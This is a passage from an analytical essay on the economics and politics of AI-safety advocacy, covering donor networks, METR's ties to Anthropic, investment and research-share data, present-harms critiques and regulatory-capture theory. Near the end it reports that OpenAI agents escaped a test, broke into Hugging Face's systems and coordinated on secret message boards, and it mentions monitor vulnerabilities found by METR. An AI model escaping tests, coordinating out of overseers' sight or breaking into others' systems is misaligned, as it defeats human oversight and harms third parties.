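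That fits the first two steps of the cycle very well. The rest of the list fits less well, because many winners were ordinary computer scientists who could make a living without a theory of extinction, working on projects such as getting a robot to explain its decisions.

The institute's later finances weaken the crude version of the charge. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin gave it cryptocurrency that it converted into about $665 million. When it published its letters of 2023 and 2025, it was among the richest organisations in the field and had little need to raise money by frightening donors.

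Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, matters more to the network as a whole. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports that the organisation spent $336 million on AI safety research, and cites the sum as a sign of how much fears about superintelligence influence where resources go. Longterm Wiki, a website that collects grant records, gives the same figure for 2017 to 2024 and calculates that it was about 12 per cent of the organisation's total giving. The largest funder in Sacks's "complex" therefore gave most of its money to other causes.

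The sums have grown since. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures progress in AI, lists every donation of $70,000 or more in *Funders*, including $8.5 million from Coefficient Giving in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. Bass would expect this increase, because Anthropic's value had risen sharply. But AI had also improved a great deal, and a donor who cares about AI would want to spend more on measuring it, whatever shares he owned.

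Bass says Anthropic stock makes up most of the foundation's portfolio. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* did not verify his claims, but its figures allow a rough check. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved the shares into a nonprofit in early 2025. Forbes later estimated them at no more than 0.8 per cent of Anthropic, or about $7.7 billion at its May 2026 valuation. The latest tax filing of the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, shows $10.1 billion in assets and does not name Anthropic. If Good Ventures holds the shares and its other assets have kept their value, the shares make up at most about 44 per cent of its portfolio.

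That is less than Bass claimed, but still a lot. Moskovitz replied that he gets no personal benefit from the shares. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, replied that the shares did not go to his organisation, which is legally separate from Good Ventures. Neither reply removes the incentive entirely, because people who give money away professionally also want more of it to give. However, a donor who mainly wanted to raise Anthropic's valuation would be unwise to encourage talk of banning superintelligence.

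### Fellows, reporters and video creators

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of AI fellows in Washington through an organisation called Horizon. Current and former fellows worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State Departments, and for the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, both of which help write the rules on AI. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of fellows.

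The same Politico story also covered think tanks, and in a passage quoted in Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), it reported that Open Philanthropy gave the RAND Corporation two grants that year, $5.5 million in April for research on the risks of advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend both at his discretion. In September he joined the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board, and he left the trust in December.

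Supporters answered that the fellows fill a gap in technical expertise, according to Sumability's *Silicon Valley Billionaires Fund AI Fellows in Government to Influence Policy*. Congress does lack such expertise, and scientific societies have sent it fellows since the 1970s. But a chemical society, for example, seldom wants Congress to adopt a particular view of chemistry. Ethics experts worried about fellows who help draft legislation on the subject their funder cares about, and a senator's constituents would reasonably want to know who pays the people drafting it.

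Journalism grants raise a similar problem. Coefficient Giving has made two grants totaling $3.7 million to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which acknowledges that most of its funding as of 2025 came from Coefficient Giving. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile account, lists fellows at the Los Angeles Times, NBC News, Bloomberg, TIME and The Guardian, some for up to two years. Wilcox (2026), a software engineer writing in The Blaze, adds that Tarbell offers institutions grants of $50,000 to $500,000 or more.

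Tarbell says that donors have no control over its reporting, and a fellow at Bloomberg presumably has to satisfy Bloomberg's editors. The fellows could still be more worried about AI risk than other reporters, since a young reporter who finds it silly is less likely to apply. A list of the newspapers where fellows worked isn't enough to establish whether their articles were any different, but one could compare those articles with the work of colleagues on the same beat.

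The Center for AI Safety has gone to the public more directly by paying video creators, as the physicist and science video maker Sabine Hossenfelder described in September 2026. These payments are harder to defend than a fellowship unless the creator discloses them, because viewers usually assume a video gives its maker's own opinion and have no editor to rely on. Wilcox makes a similar point about Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic looked spontaneous although a communications firm was seeking interviews for him the next day. That shows planning, but some people who sincerely want to warn the world also hire publicists so that they will be heard.

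Weiss-Blatt and Sacks are right, then, that a connected network exists. One foundation's money can reach a committee aide, the reporter who calls him and the think-tank expert whom the reporter quotes, and a reader who counts these as three independent opinions is mistaken. But the payments are nearly useless for deciding whether any of the three believes what he says, because a donor who fears extinction would rather pay people who fear it too.

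### METR's ties to Anthropic

METR tests how much advanced AI systems can do on their own and whether their developers could lose control of them. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the access of an employee, and gave METR as an example. Sacks responded the next day, in a post that Townhall (2026) reproduced, that Amodei should stop pretending METR was independent when it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

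The part about investors is true but rather weak. METR says on its website that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. The rule on employee donations is stricter than it used to be. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to such gifts, within limits, and admitted that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

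METR's first large grant came in October 2024 from the Audacious Project, a group of donors that the conference organisation TED brings together. The group committed about $38 million to METR and RAND for a joint project named Canary, including about $17 million for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). The donors RAND (2024) named include the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott and the Skoll Foundation, but not Moskovitz. In August 2026 METR's *Updates* announced commitments of another $71 million over six months.

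METR's funding does connect to Anthropic's investors in two ways. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, and Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* records $120,000 of his money for METR in 2025, plus a matching pledge of $428,000. Together these are less than one per cent of the $71 million. The other connection is through RAND, to which Open Philanthropy gave $10 million for Canary in September 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*. SE Gyges (2026) reports in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR's latest funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where the money would end up, but concedes that he cannot prove it. If he is right, and the $10 million is part of the $71 million, Moskovitz's circle supplied about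 a seventh of the total.

So Bass is wrong that METR is on Anthropic's payroll, at least as far as cash goes. METR does accept free tokens, the units of text in which AI companies measure and sell the use of their models. Gyges points out that these are worth many millions of dollars. An evaluator needs access to the model it evaluates, but METR also uses the tokens for its own research and engineering, and the companies could withdraw them. Pooled funds may also become a problem. METR takes money from a fund at Longview Philanthropy, where Pirate Wires expects some of the new AI fortunes to go, and it will have to decide how its ban on employees' donations applies to money that arrives through such a fund.

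Sacks's charge is better supported when it comes to staff. METR has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with staff from those companies. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) mentions former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on METR's team. METR grew out of a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded under Karnofsky, who is now at Anthropic. Gyges thinks METR would probably fail the standard for accountants, which requires auditors to step aside if they have lived with or dated the people they audit.

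It would be hard to find anyone who passes, because most people who know how to test a frontier model learned it at a frontier developer or from someone who did. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Barnes was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money she had raised.

Gyges and Sacks use much the same evidence to reach opposite conclusions. If the companies must slow down, Sacks wants them to do it voluntarily, without a system of government approval. Gyges wants the government to impose oversight that a company cannot refuse. He argues that about 35 employees cannot monitor a company with thousands, and that Anthropic could throw them out.

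Anthropic answered some of this in October 2026. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and named SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators. Six METR employees received office space and company hardware, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, and METR may publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions. Protos had described the agreement as lasting eight weeks. None of this gives METR any power over Anthropic, so Gyges's last objection stands.

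METR's published findings are probably a better guide to its independence than its list of donors. In March 2026 it reported new vulnerabilities in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, which a less independent evaluator might have kept quiet. In November it concluded that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with wide uncertainty, and that AI's own work on AI research had probably caused most of the increase. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi notes that METR's team had not expected this, and that some of the key findings were redacted from the public version.

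Bass could reply that the cycle depends on alarming results. He would have more difficulty explaining METR's best-known result of 2025, a randomized trial in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI tools. Sceptics quoted it for months, and an organisation that existed to make AI look frightening would have had good reason not to publish it.

### Better pay elsewhere and money on the other side

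Defenders often say the advocates could earn more by building AI. As a rough indication of the gap, Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that the median American professor of philosophy, political science or economics earns between $80,000 and $124,000, depending on the subject, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Several well-known academics have recently moved into the industry.

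This is a good reply for people who stay at universities and small nonprofits, a few of whom have also given up shares worth millions. It has been weaker since Anthropic was founded, because a young researcher who fears extinction can now earn a very large salary working on safety at a frontier developer. Hashim himself worries that the companies are absorbing the outside experts who might have criticized them.

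Defenders also say that there is nothing sinister about philanthropy. Donors pay for most campaigns, including those against smoking and for gun rights, and critics were able to map the AI network largely because Coefficient Giving and its grantees publish their grants. This is a fair defense of the funders, but published grants are less help to people reading a newspaper or watching a video, who will not look up a grants database first.

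The opponents of regulation also spend heavily. Marc Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman founded Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates friendly to AI and, as Texas Public Radio notes, campaigns against those who want regulation. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, over thirty times what Open Philanthropy had set aside for the first Horizon fellows. Opponents of regulation have also paid online creators. Selection works the same way here, since a venture capital firm that invests in AI is unlikely to employ many people who think AI development should stop. LeCun, the sceptic, now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, as Astral Codex Ten points out.

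Brockman's reported conduct is hard to reconcile with the view that AI people talk of catastrophe simply to raise money. In 2017 Page Hedley, then OpenAI's adviser on policy and ethics, proposed that the company help build a coalition of laboratories to avert a catastrophic arms race. Hedley recalls that Brockman could not see how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors and kept returning to how to raise more money.

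## Whether the warnings have shifted research budgets and attention

The advocates' warnings may have changed other people's spending and concerns, whatever the advocates want. Robert Atkinson of ITIF thought alarm would deprive AI of investment and direct the remaining money to controlling AI instead of enabling it. People who study discrimination or surveillance complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms.

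### Investment in AI since 2015

When ITIF announced the winner of the Luddite Award, it warned that panic could hold AI back by "discouraging more robust public and private investment". Global corporate investment in AI then grew about 23-fold, from $25 billion in 2015 to $582 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*.

That total covers acquisitions, minority stakes, private investment and share offerings, but not what companies spend on their own data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect for 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion. Not all of this is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses, but most of the latest quarter's spending went on chips and data centres, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a Financial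 Times report.

Public money has grown too, from a much lower base. Despite Atkinson's fears about nervous legislators, the US government's obligations under AI contracts rose from $261 million in 2022 to $675 million in 2024 and $7.2 billion in 2026, according to Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* (2026).

The Stanford series contains one slump, in which corporate investment fell from $361 billion in 2021 to $253 billion in 2022 and $201 billion in 2023, the year of the pause letter and the extinction statement. But most of the fall came before either document, while interest rates were rising and technology shares were dropping. By 2025 investment was nearly three times its 2023 level.

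None of this proves that the warnings had no effect, because investment might have grown thirtyfold without them. Testing that would require a comparison group of countries whose investors never heard the warnings from Hawking or Musk, and no such group exists. Researchers can at least compare countries that became alarmed about nuclear power after an accident with countries that did not. But warnings about AI reached investors everywhere at about the same time, and so did ChatGPT, which would have attracted a great deal of money regardless of warnings about extinction.

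Fear of extinction does not seem to be limiting spending now. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion in October, but Fitzgerald attributes this to suppliers delivering capacity late. Investors are worried mainly about the cost. Finance.ua reports that the largest technology companies lost nearly $900 billion in market value after their quarterly results, and that Amazon, Google and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more cash than they brought in.

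Atkinson also feared that the warnings would slow adoption, and the evidence for this is slightly stronger. Generative AI reached about 53 per cent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI. But the United States, which invests far more in AI than any other country, ranks only 24th in adoption, at 28.3 per cent. Warnings of doom may have put Americans off, but dislike of the products or fear for their jobs could equally have done so, and the ranking alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

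Other critics make the opposite claim. Brian Merchant thinks that talk of an all-powerful machine helps companies sell it, and the Palladium essayist thinks such talk inspired people to found laboratories. If they are right about the net effect, the warnings brought money in, and Atkinson is wrong. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT caused the surge of investment, which then caused more people to worry about extinction. On this account, investment and alarm would rise together even if neither the warnings nor the hype about them affected investment.

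### How much of the money goes to safety

Any figure for safety's share depends on what counts as safety, and the definitions differ enormously.

The narrowest counts of AI safety funding include only donors who worry about catastrophe. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for 2017. Corporate investment in AI that year was $54 billion, about 6,000 times as much.

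Donations have risen steeply since. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for grant seekers, Coefficient Giving is more than doubling its AI safety donations this year. Longview Philanthropy's running total for AI went from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, and the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic plans to give up to $100 million. Many of the digest's figures are best guesses, and it counts some money twice because funders give through one another. The donations also pay for training programmes, events and policy work, so only part of the money goes to research.

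Even under very generous assumptions, funding for AI safety is small compared with what technology companies spend. Suppose Coefficient Giving spent $1 billion on AI safety in 2026, roughly what it reportedly gave to all causes in 2025. Suppose also that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, spent all of the $1 billion it plans to give away this year on safety, although much of that money is for other causes, such as the life sciences. If Longview kept up its pace and the smaller funders gave what they planned, the total would be about $2.5 billion, or about a third of one per cent of what four technology companies expect to spend on buildings and equipment.

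Governments have also added some money. The best-known programme is the UK AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as a taskforce with an initial £100 million. The same four companies spend that much in under two hours at their 2026 rate. The institute also defines its subject more broadly than the donors do, covering cyberattacks and criminal misuse as well as loss of control.

People in the field still think safety research gets too little money. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out of a scientific meeting in May and was meant to encourage enough investment for safety research to keep pace with AI capabilities. A critic who suspects fundraising would expect researchers to ask for more, but the request also makes sense if the researchers are right that funding is too low.

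The biggest gap in these estimates is AI companies' own spending on safety. The companies do not publish safety budgets that follow a common definition, and it is hard to see how they could, because the cost of training on human ratings, for example, could count as either safety or product development. OpenAI did give a figure in July 2023, when it promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on the control of superintelligence, but it disbanded the team less than a year later.

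Counting people avoids some of these problems. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 620 people work full-time on technical AI safety. The field is still small, but this is more than the 484 that an earlier version of the analysis had predicted.

### Safety's share of published research

Published papers are easier to measure than research funding. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University used a machine-learning classifier to find safety research in a very large collection of academic articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. The number published each year grew by 312 per cent over the period, but they made up only about 2 per cent of AI research.

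ETO defines safety research as work on ensuring that AI systems perform their intended functions "with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. That includes work on bias, explainability and resistance to malicious inputs, as well as alignment. It generally excludes philosophical arguments about fairness, and work on public policy is less likely to qualify. So the 2 per cent includes much research on present harms, and the share that concerns extinction must be smaller. The count omits articles published only in Chinese and research that companies keep private.

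*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) uses a narrower definition of safety but reports a larger number. It covers all 55,794 papers that the three leading machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026, not yet including the last conference of 2026. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract, with ethics and fairness separate from safety. Safety's share rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026, with the sharpest rise between 2023 and 2024.

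The two counts are compatible. ETO's covers all AI research, including many articles that apply AI to medicine or farming, while the three conferences attract the people who work on the models themselves. The conferences' 8.3 per cent is the better evidence for the claim that safety has taken over, because they are the most prestigious places to publish and the share is still rising.

But most of the safety papers are about problems other than extinction. The largest group, 657 of 2,328, concerns interpretability, or working out what happens inside a model. The next largest groups concern training models to do as people want and defending them against attacks. Only 34 papers are about models that scheme or deceive, and nine are about controlling models that might be doing so. Much of the safety research would also be useful to businesses that want reliable chatbots, such as banks.

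The growth does not come mainly from the donors either. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found a link to one of the safety organisations or funders it tracks in five of the nine safety papers from 2019 and 150 of the 954 from 2026. The method misses some links, but far too few to reverse the trend. The funding cycle described by Weiss-Blatt and Bass therefore does not obviously reach most of the new authors. The warnings may still have influenced them without funding, for example through open letters.

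National figures weaken the case that warnings alone drove the growth in AI safety research. ETO's *AI safety* page, with data to 2024, shows that American output of safety articles grew by 66 per cent over five years, while China's grew by 365 per cent and India's by 1,481 per cent. Open letters and lobbying were concentrated in the United States and Britain. China and India started from lower levels, and their AI research was growing quickly anyway, but the pattern looks more like the spread of a research field than the result of a campaign in Washington.

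Safety research accounts for a noticeable share of papers at the top conferences but a tiny share of the funding. Atkinson's prediction that only research on control would survive was far off.

### The complaint about present harms

The critics who worry about present harms mostly want more regulation of AI, so they have little in common with Atkinson. Their most ambitious argument is in "The TESCREAL bundle", a 2024 paper by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. Gebru left Google in 2020 in a dispute over an earlier paper on the risks of language models. TESCREAL is the 2024 paper's acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that our influence on the distant future matters most.

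Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can test a system built for a definite task, but nobody can properly test AGI for safety because it has no such task. They trace the wish to build AGI to these movements, and the movements to twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, developers talk about "safety" and the good of humanity to avoid answering for systems that harm marginalised people and concentrate power. They want researchers to build systems with defined purposes instead.

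If Gebru and Torres are right, the totals for safety spending are misleading, because a grant to make AGI safe would be part of the effort to build AGI and should be counted with the companies' spending. This argument fits a safety team at OpenAI better than it fits MIRI, which wants nobody to build AGI. Gebru and Torres's history of eugenics, even if accurate, also doesn't show how many regulators have neglected discrimination because they were thinking about extinction.

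In a June 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply by the philosopher Huw Price, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The editorial went further than *Nature*'s editors had in 2016, when they wanted only to add other worries to the discussion.

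Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, has made similar arguments for years. In autumn 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation, she lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Philip Ball, who quotes her in Prospect, complains that interviewers are too quick to believe people from the industry, whether they promise paradise or doom, and ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box". He also quotes Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who fears that regulators who plan for a "future fantasy" will give up on governing existing technology.

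*AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), by Branko Marcetic, supplied examples in the magazine Jacobin the same month. It retells a CNN report about an American military analyst who used a chatbot to study a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot falsely identified components for a nuclear weapons programme, and military planes had taken off before officials discovered the mistake. Marcetic says people are so fixated on superintelligence that they forget what error-prone software is doing now, though he does not say they should stop worrying about superintelligence.

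His examples are a good argument for regulating military chatbots, but they are weaker evidence of forgetting. CNN published its investigation nine days after the *Newsnight* interview in which Hinton discussed extinction, so at least one large news organisation could cover both.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* sets out the steps needed to show that talk of extinction is to blame for neglect of present harms, and questions most of them. If the argument is that such talk increases hype and investment, it has to show both that the talk causes the increase and that the increase draws attention away from present harms. A boom in AI products might just as easily draw attention to the harm they do. If the argument is that the talk makes technology executives more prominent, they would probably have been prominent anyway because they run very large companies. The paper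 accepts that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract from present harms, but notes that they could do this without mentioning extinction.

### The experiments of Hoes and Gilardi

The best direct test of whether the warnings make readers lose interest in present harms comes from the University of Zurich. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited participants through Prolific, a platform for research volunteers, with no one taking part twice.

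Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The fourth, a control group, read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not distort the results.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. The first study asked only about *capability*, meaning how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, a given effect. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this mixed up two things, so the second study asked about *likelihood* within ten years and *impact* if the effect occurred. The third study used all three measures.

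The table gives the effects of the existential headlines. A positive number means that people who read them gave higher ratings. The P value is the probability of finding an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference. The adjusted P value accounts for the number of hypotheses tested, because testing more of them makes it more likely that some effects will appear by chance.

| What participants rated | Study and scale | Effect | P | Adjusted P |
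|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 (1 to 5) | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 3 (1 to 5) | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 (1 to 5) | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 3 (1 to 5) | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 (1 to 10) | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
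| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 (1 to 10) | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, the seven results in the lower part of the table should be negative, but only one is. That result, from the second study, deserves some weight because it is the largest in the table and narrowly misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05. But it did not recur in the third study, which was larger. In every group of the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

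Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of systematic distraction, though the title of their article makes a much stronger claim. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes was again cautious, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Some defenders of the advocates prefer the stronger version. According to *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, Hoes checked the claim about distraction and it "simply is not true".

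The experiments do not support so strong a conclusion. A participant could rate every harm at ten, but a newspaper's front page has limited space and a committee has limited time. Critics complain that a story about extinction takes the place of one about a biased hiring tool. If that happens, readers never see the second story and cannot become concerned about it. We can also infer little about years of coverage from five headlines shown on one occasion. And the participants were members of the public, whereas Ball and Stilgoe are worried about interviewers, regulators and ministers.

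*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, agrees with this narrower reading. It counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It contrasts them with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI make documented harms less visible.

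Extinction may be a poor subject for monopolising public attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about it have not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the danger to their own lives. They report that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. They work for organisations that want the public to engage with AI policy, so they have a practical reason to learn which messages work.

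### Laboratories, donors and legislators

Evidence about institutions is patchier, and some of it favours the critics.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) classified papers on safety and reliability from leading AI companies and universities. It found that the companies' research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing before release, while attention to problems in products already in use, such as bias, had waned. Gebru and Bender complain about this shift. Talk of extinction may have encouraged it, but companies also have a commercial reason not to publish studies of faults in the products they sell. Stanford HAI similarly finds that nearly all leading developers report how capable their models are, while their reporting on responsible-AI tests is spotty. Recorded AI incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025.

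Researchers could test for crowding out more directly with the conference papers, since the public data behind *How much of ML research is about AI safety* include a class for ethics and fairness. If that class shrank while safety research grew, the critics would have a much better case than they have now. A smaller share would not be enough, because other subjects lose share when one grows quickly. The number of ethics and fairness papers would also have to fall, or grow more slowly than before.

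Among donors, the clearest sign of crowding out is in global health. *Historical EA funding data* (2025), a rough tally of grants within effective altruism, suggests that AI and other long-term causes were reducing the money for global health. Data added later changed some of the conclusions, so this evidence is tentative. But the mechanism is plausible, because a donor with a fixed budget who gives more to AI has to give less to something else, such as bed nets or vaccines. Research on biased algorithms has mostly relied on universities and on foundations outside the movement, so it had less to lose from this shift.

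Legislators have continued to address present harms. The European Union was still negotiating its AI Act when the extinction statement appeared in May 2023. The final law bans practices such as social scoring, regulates AI in hiring and credit, and sets rules on systemic risks from the most capable models. In Britain, a House of Lords committee sided with the critics. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, though it did not rule out catastrophe.

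The British government provides the critics' best examples. Its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 concentrated on the most capable models, and more than a hundred organisations, including trade unions, protested that it had marginalised the people AI already affected. The government's AI Safety Institute owed its existence largely to fears about advanced AI. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias, which is a present harm. However, they justified the change by citing national security and crime, which are also present concerns, and they removed "safety" from the name, so the change hardly favoured work on extinction risk.

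Present harms have also become harder to separate from the future ones that advocates warn about. In July 2026 AI agents from OpenAI escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in the left-wing magazine The Nation, Futrelle (2026) wrote that some 1,200 agents had coordinated the operation on secret message boards, and that such incidents called for both fear and aggressive regulation. The break-in had a real victim, so it counts as a present harm, but it was also the loss of control that advocates had been warning about. A regulator that made companies monitor their agents properly would work on both problems with the same budget, and would not face the choice that *Nature* demanded in 2023.

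That does not help with bias in hiring, or with Bender's complaint about who counts as an expert. Her complaint has some support. Stanford HAI finds that industry's share of witnesses called to testify about AI rose from 13 to 37 per cent between 2017 and 2025, while academics' share fell to 15 per cent. Legislators now hear more from companies than from any other group. These figures don't show which message gained, because company witnesses include both people who fear extinction and people who dismiss the idea.

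## The charge that warnings serve to shut out competitors

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI asked a US Senate subcommittee for more regulation, although companies that testify before legislators usually ask for less. His proposals included an agency that would license the most capable AI models and could revoke those licences. Critics thought he wanted this because OpenAI could afford a licence and a future competitor might not be able to.

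### How regulation can help the companies it restrains

The economist George Stigler set out the standard version of this suspicion in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). He argued that industries generally obtain regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. A few firms each stand to gain a lot from a favourable rule, so they hire lobbyists and donate to campaigns. The cost falls on millions of customers, each of whom loses too little to organise against it. Besides subsidies, firms often want control over who may enter their market. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and had not allowed any new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

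Stigler did not need to know what any airline executive privately believed. He looked at which rules governments adopted and who gained from them.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked on regulation in Washington, added a second group in "Bootleggers and Baptists", a 1983 magazine article. In the American South, many Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers supported the same laws because they removed legal competition on Sundays. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could repeat in public, and the two groups never had to meet. Yandle's theory does not imply that the Baptists were lying, or that Sunday drinking was harmless.

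A company may welcome a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Steven Salop and David Scheffman described this strategy in "Raising Rivals' Costs" (1983). An AI company that already tests its models for dangerous abilities would spend little more if a law required the tests, while a company without testers would have to hire some.

Suppose a law requires every AI developer, whatever its size, to pay for a yearly audit that costs a hypothetical $10 million. The audit would take a larger share of a small developer's budget than of a large one's, which is why the details of a bill matter so much.

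| Developer's yearly revenue | Audit as a share of revenue, no exemption | Same, with an exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Just over $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $50 million | 20% | 0% |

Without an exemption, the law would ruin the smallest companies while barely affecting the largest. With one, small companies pay nothing, and the burden is heaviest for companies just above the threshold. A burden of 2 per cent of revenue takes a fifth of the profit of a company with a 10 per cent margin, so some companies might try to stay below the threshold or sell themselves to a larger company. The exemption therefore replaces a barrier to starting a company with a barrier to growing one. This second barrier is real but much smaller, and it affects companies that already have customers.

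### The accusers and their own interests

Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's theory to AI in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". In his account, the Baptists are people who really believe that AI could destroy humanity, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government protected a cartel of approved AI companies from startups and open-source software. He expects the bootleggers to win, as he thinks they did in American banking after 2008, when reforms meant to restrain the largest banks left them larger. Andreessen has a financial interest of his own in opposing such rules, since his firm invests in startups that they might burden.

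That October, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name of attempting regulatory capture, and warned that if they succeeded, a few companies would control AI. He was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, and Meta was giving away its language models.

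Hinton replied to Ng that his own departure from Google did not fit the theory of a conspiracy by large companies. He was right about his own case, but in Yandle's terms he is a "Baptist", someone who supports regulation on moral grounds, and his example does not rule out "bootleggers", who support it because they profit from it. Hassabis also rejected LeCun's accusation, but a denial from the accused is little evidence for or against it.

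LeCun has repeated the charge since. In November 2025, after Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude model to automate cyberattacks, he told a worried US senator that people who wanted regulatory capture were playing him, using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported that he thought Amodei "deluded". LeCun had by then left Meta to build his own company. Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo* points out that this makes him a competitor as well as a critic, because he expects his company's "world models" to replace the language models Anthropic sells. The column also reports that he called Amodei honest.

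Accepting that Amodei may honestly believe in the danger is a large concession, but his sincerity would not refute the charge, because he could still profit from shutting out competitors. The Dossier makes the same concession about most of the "doomers", but argues that the activists and the companies both want a class of permanent gatekeepers. This is plausible for the companies, but less so for campaigners who want nobody, including Anthropic, to build superintelligence.

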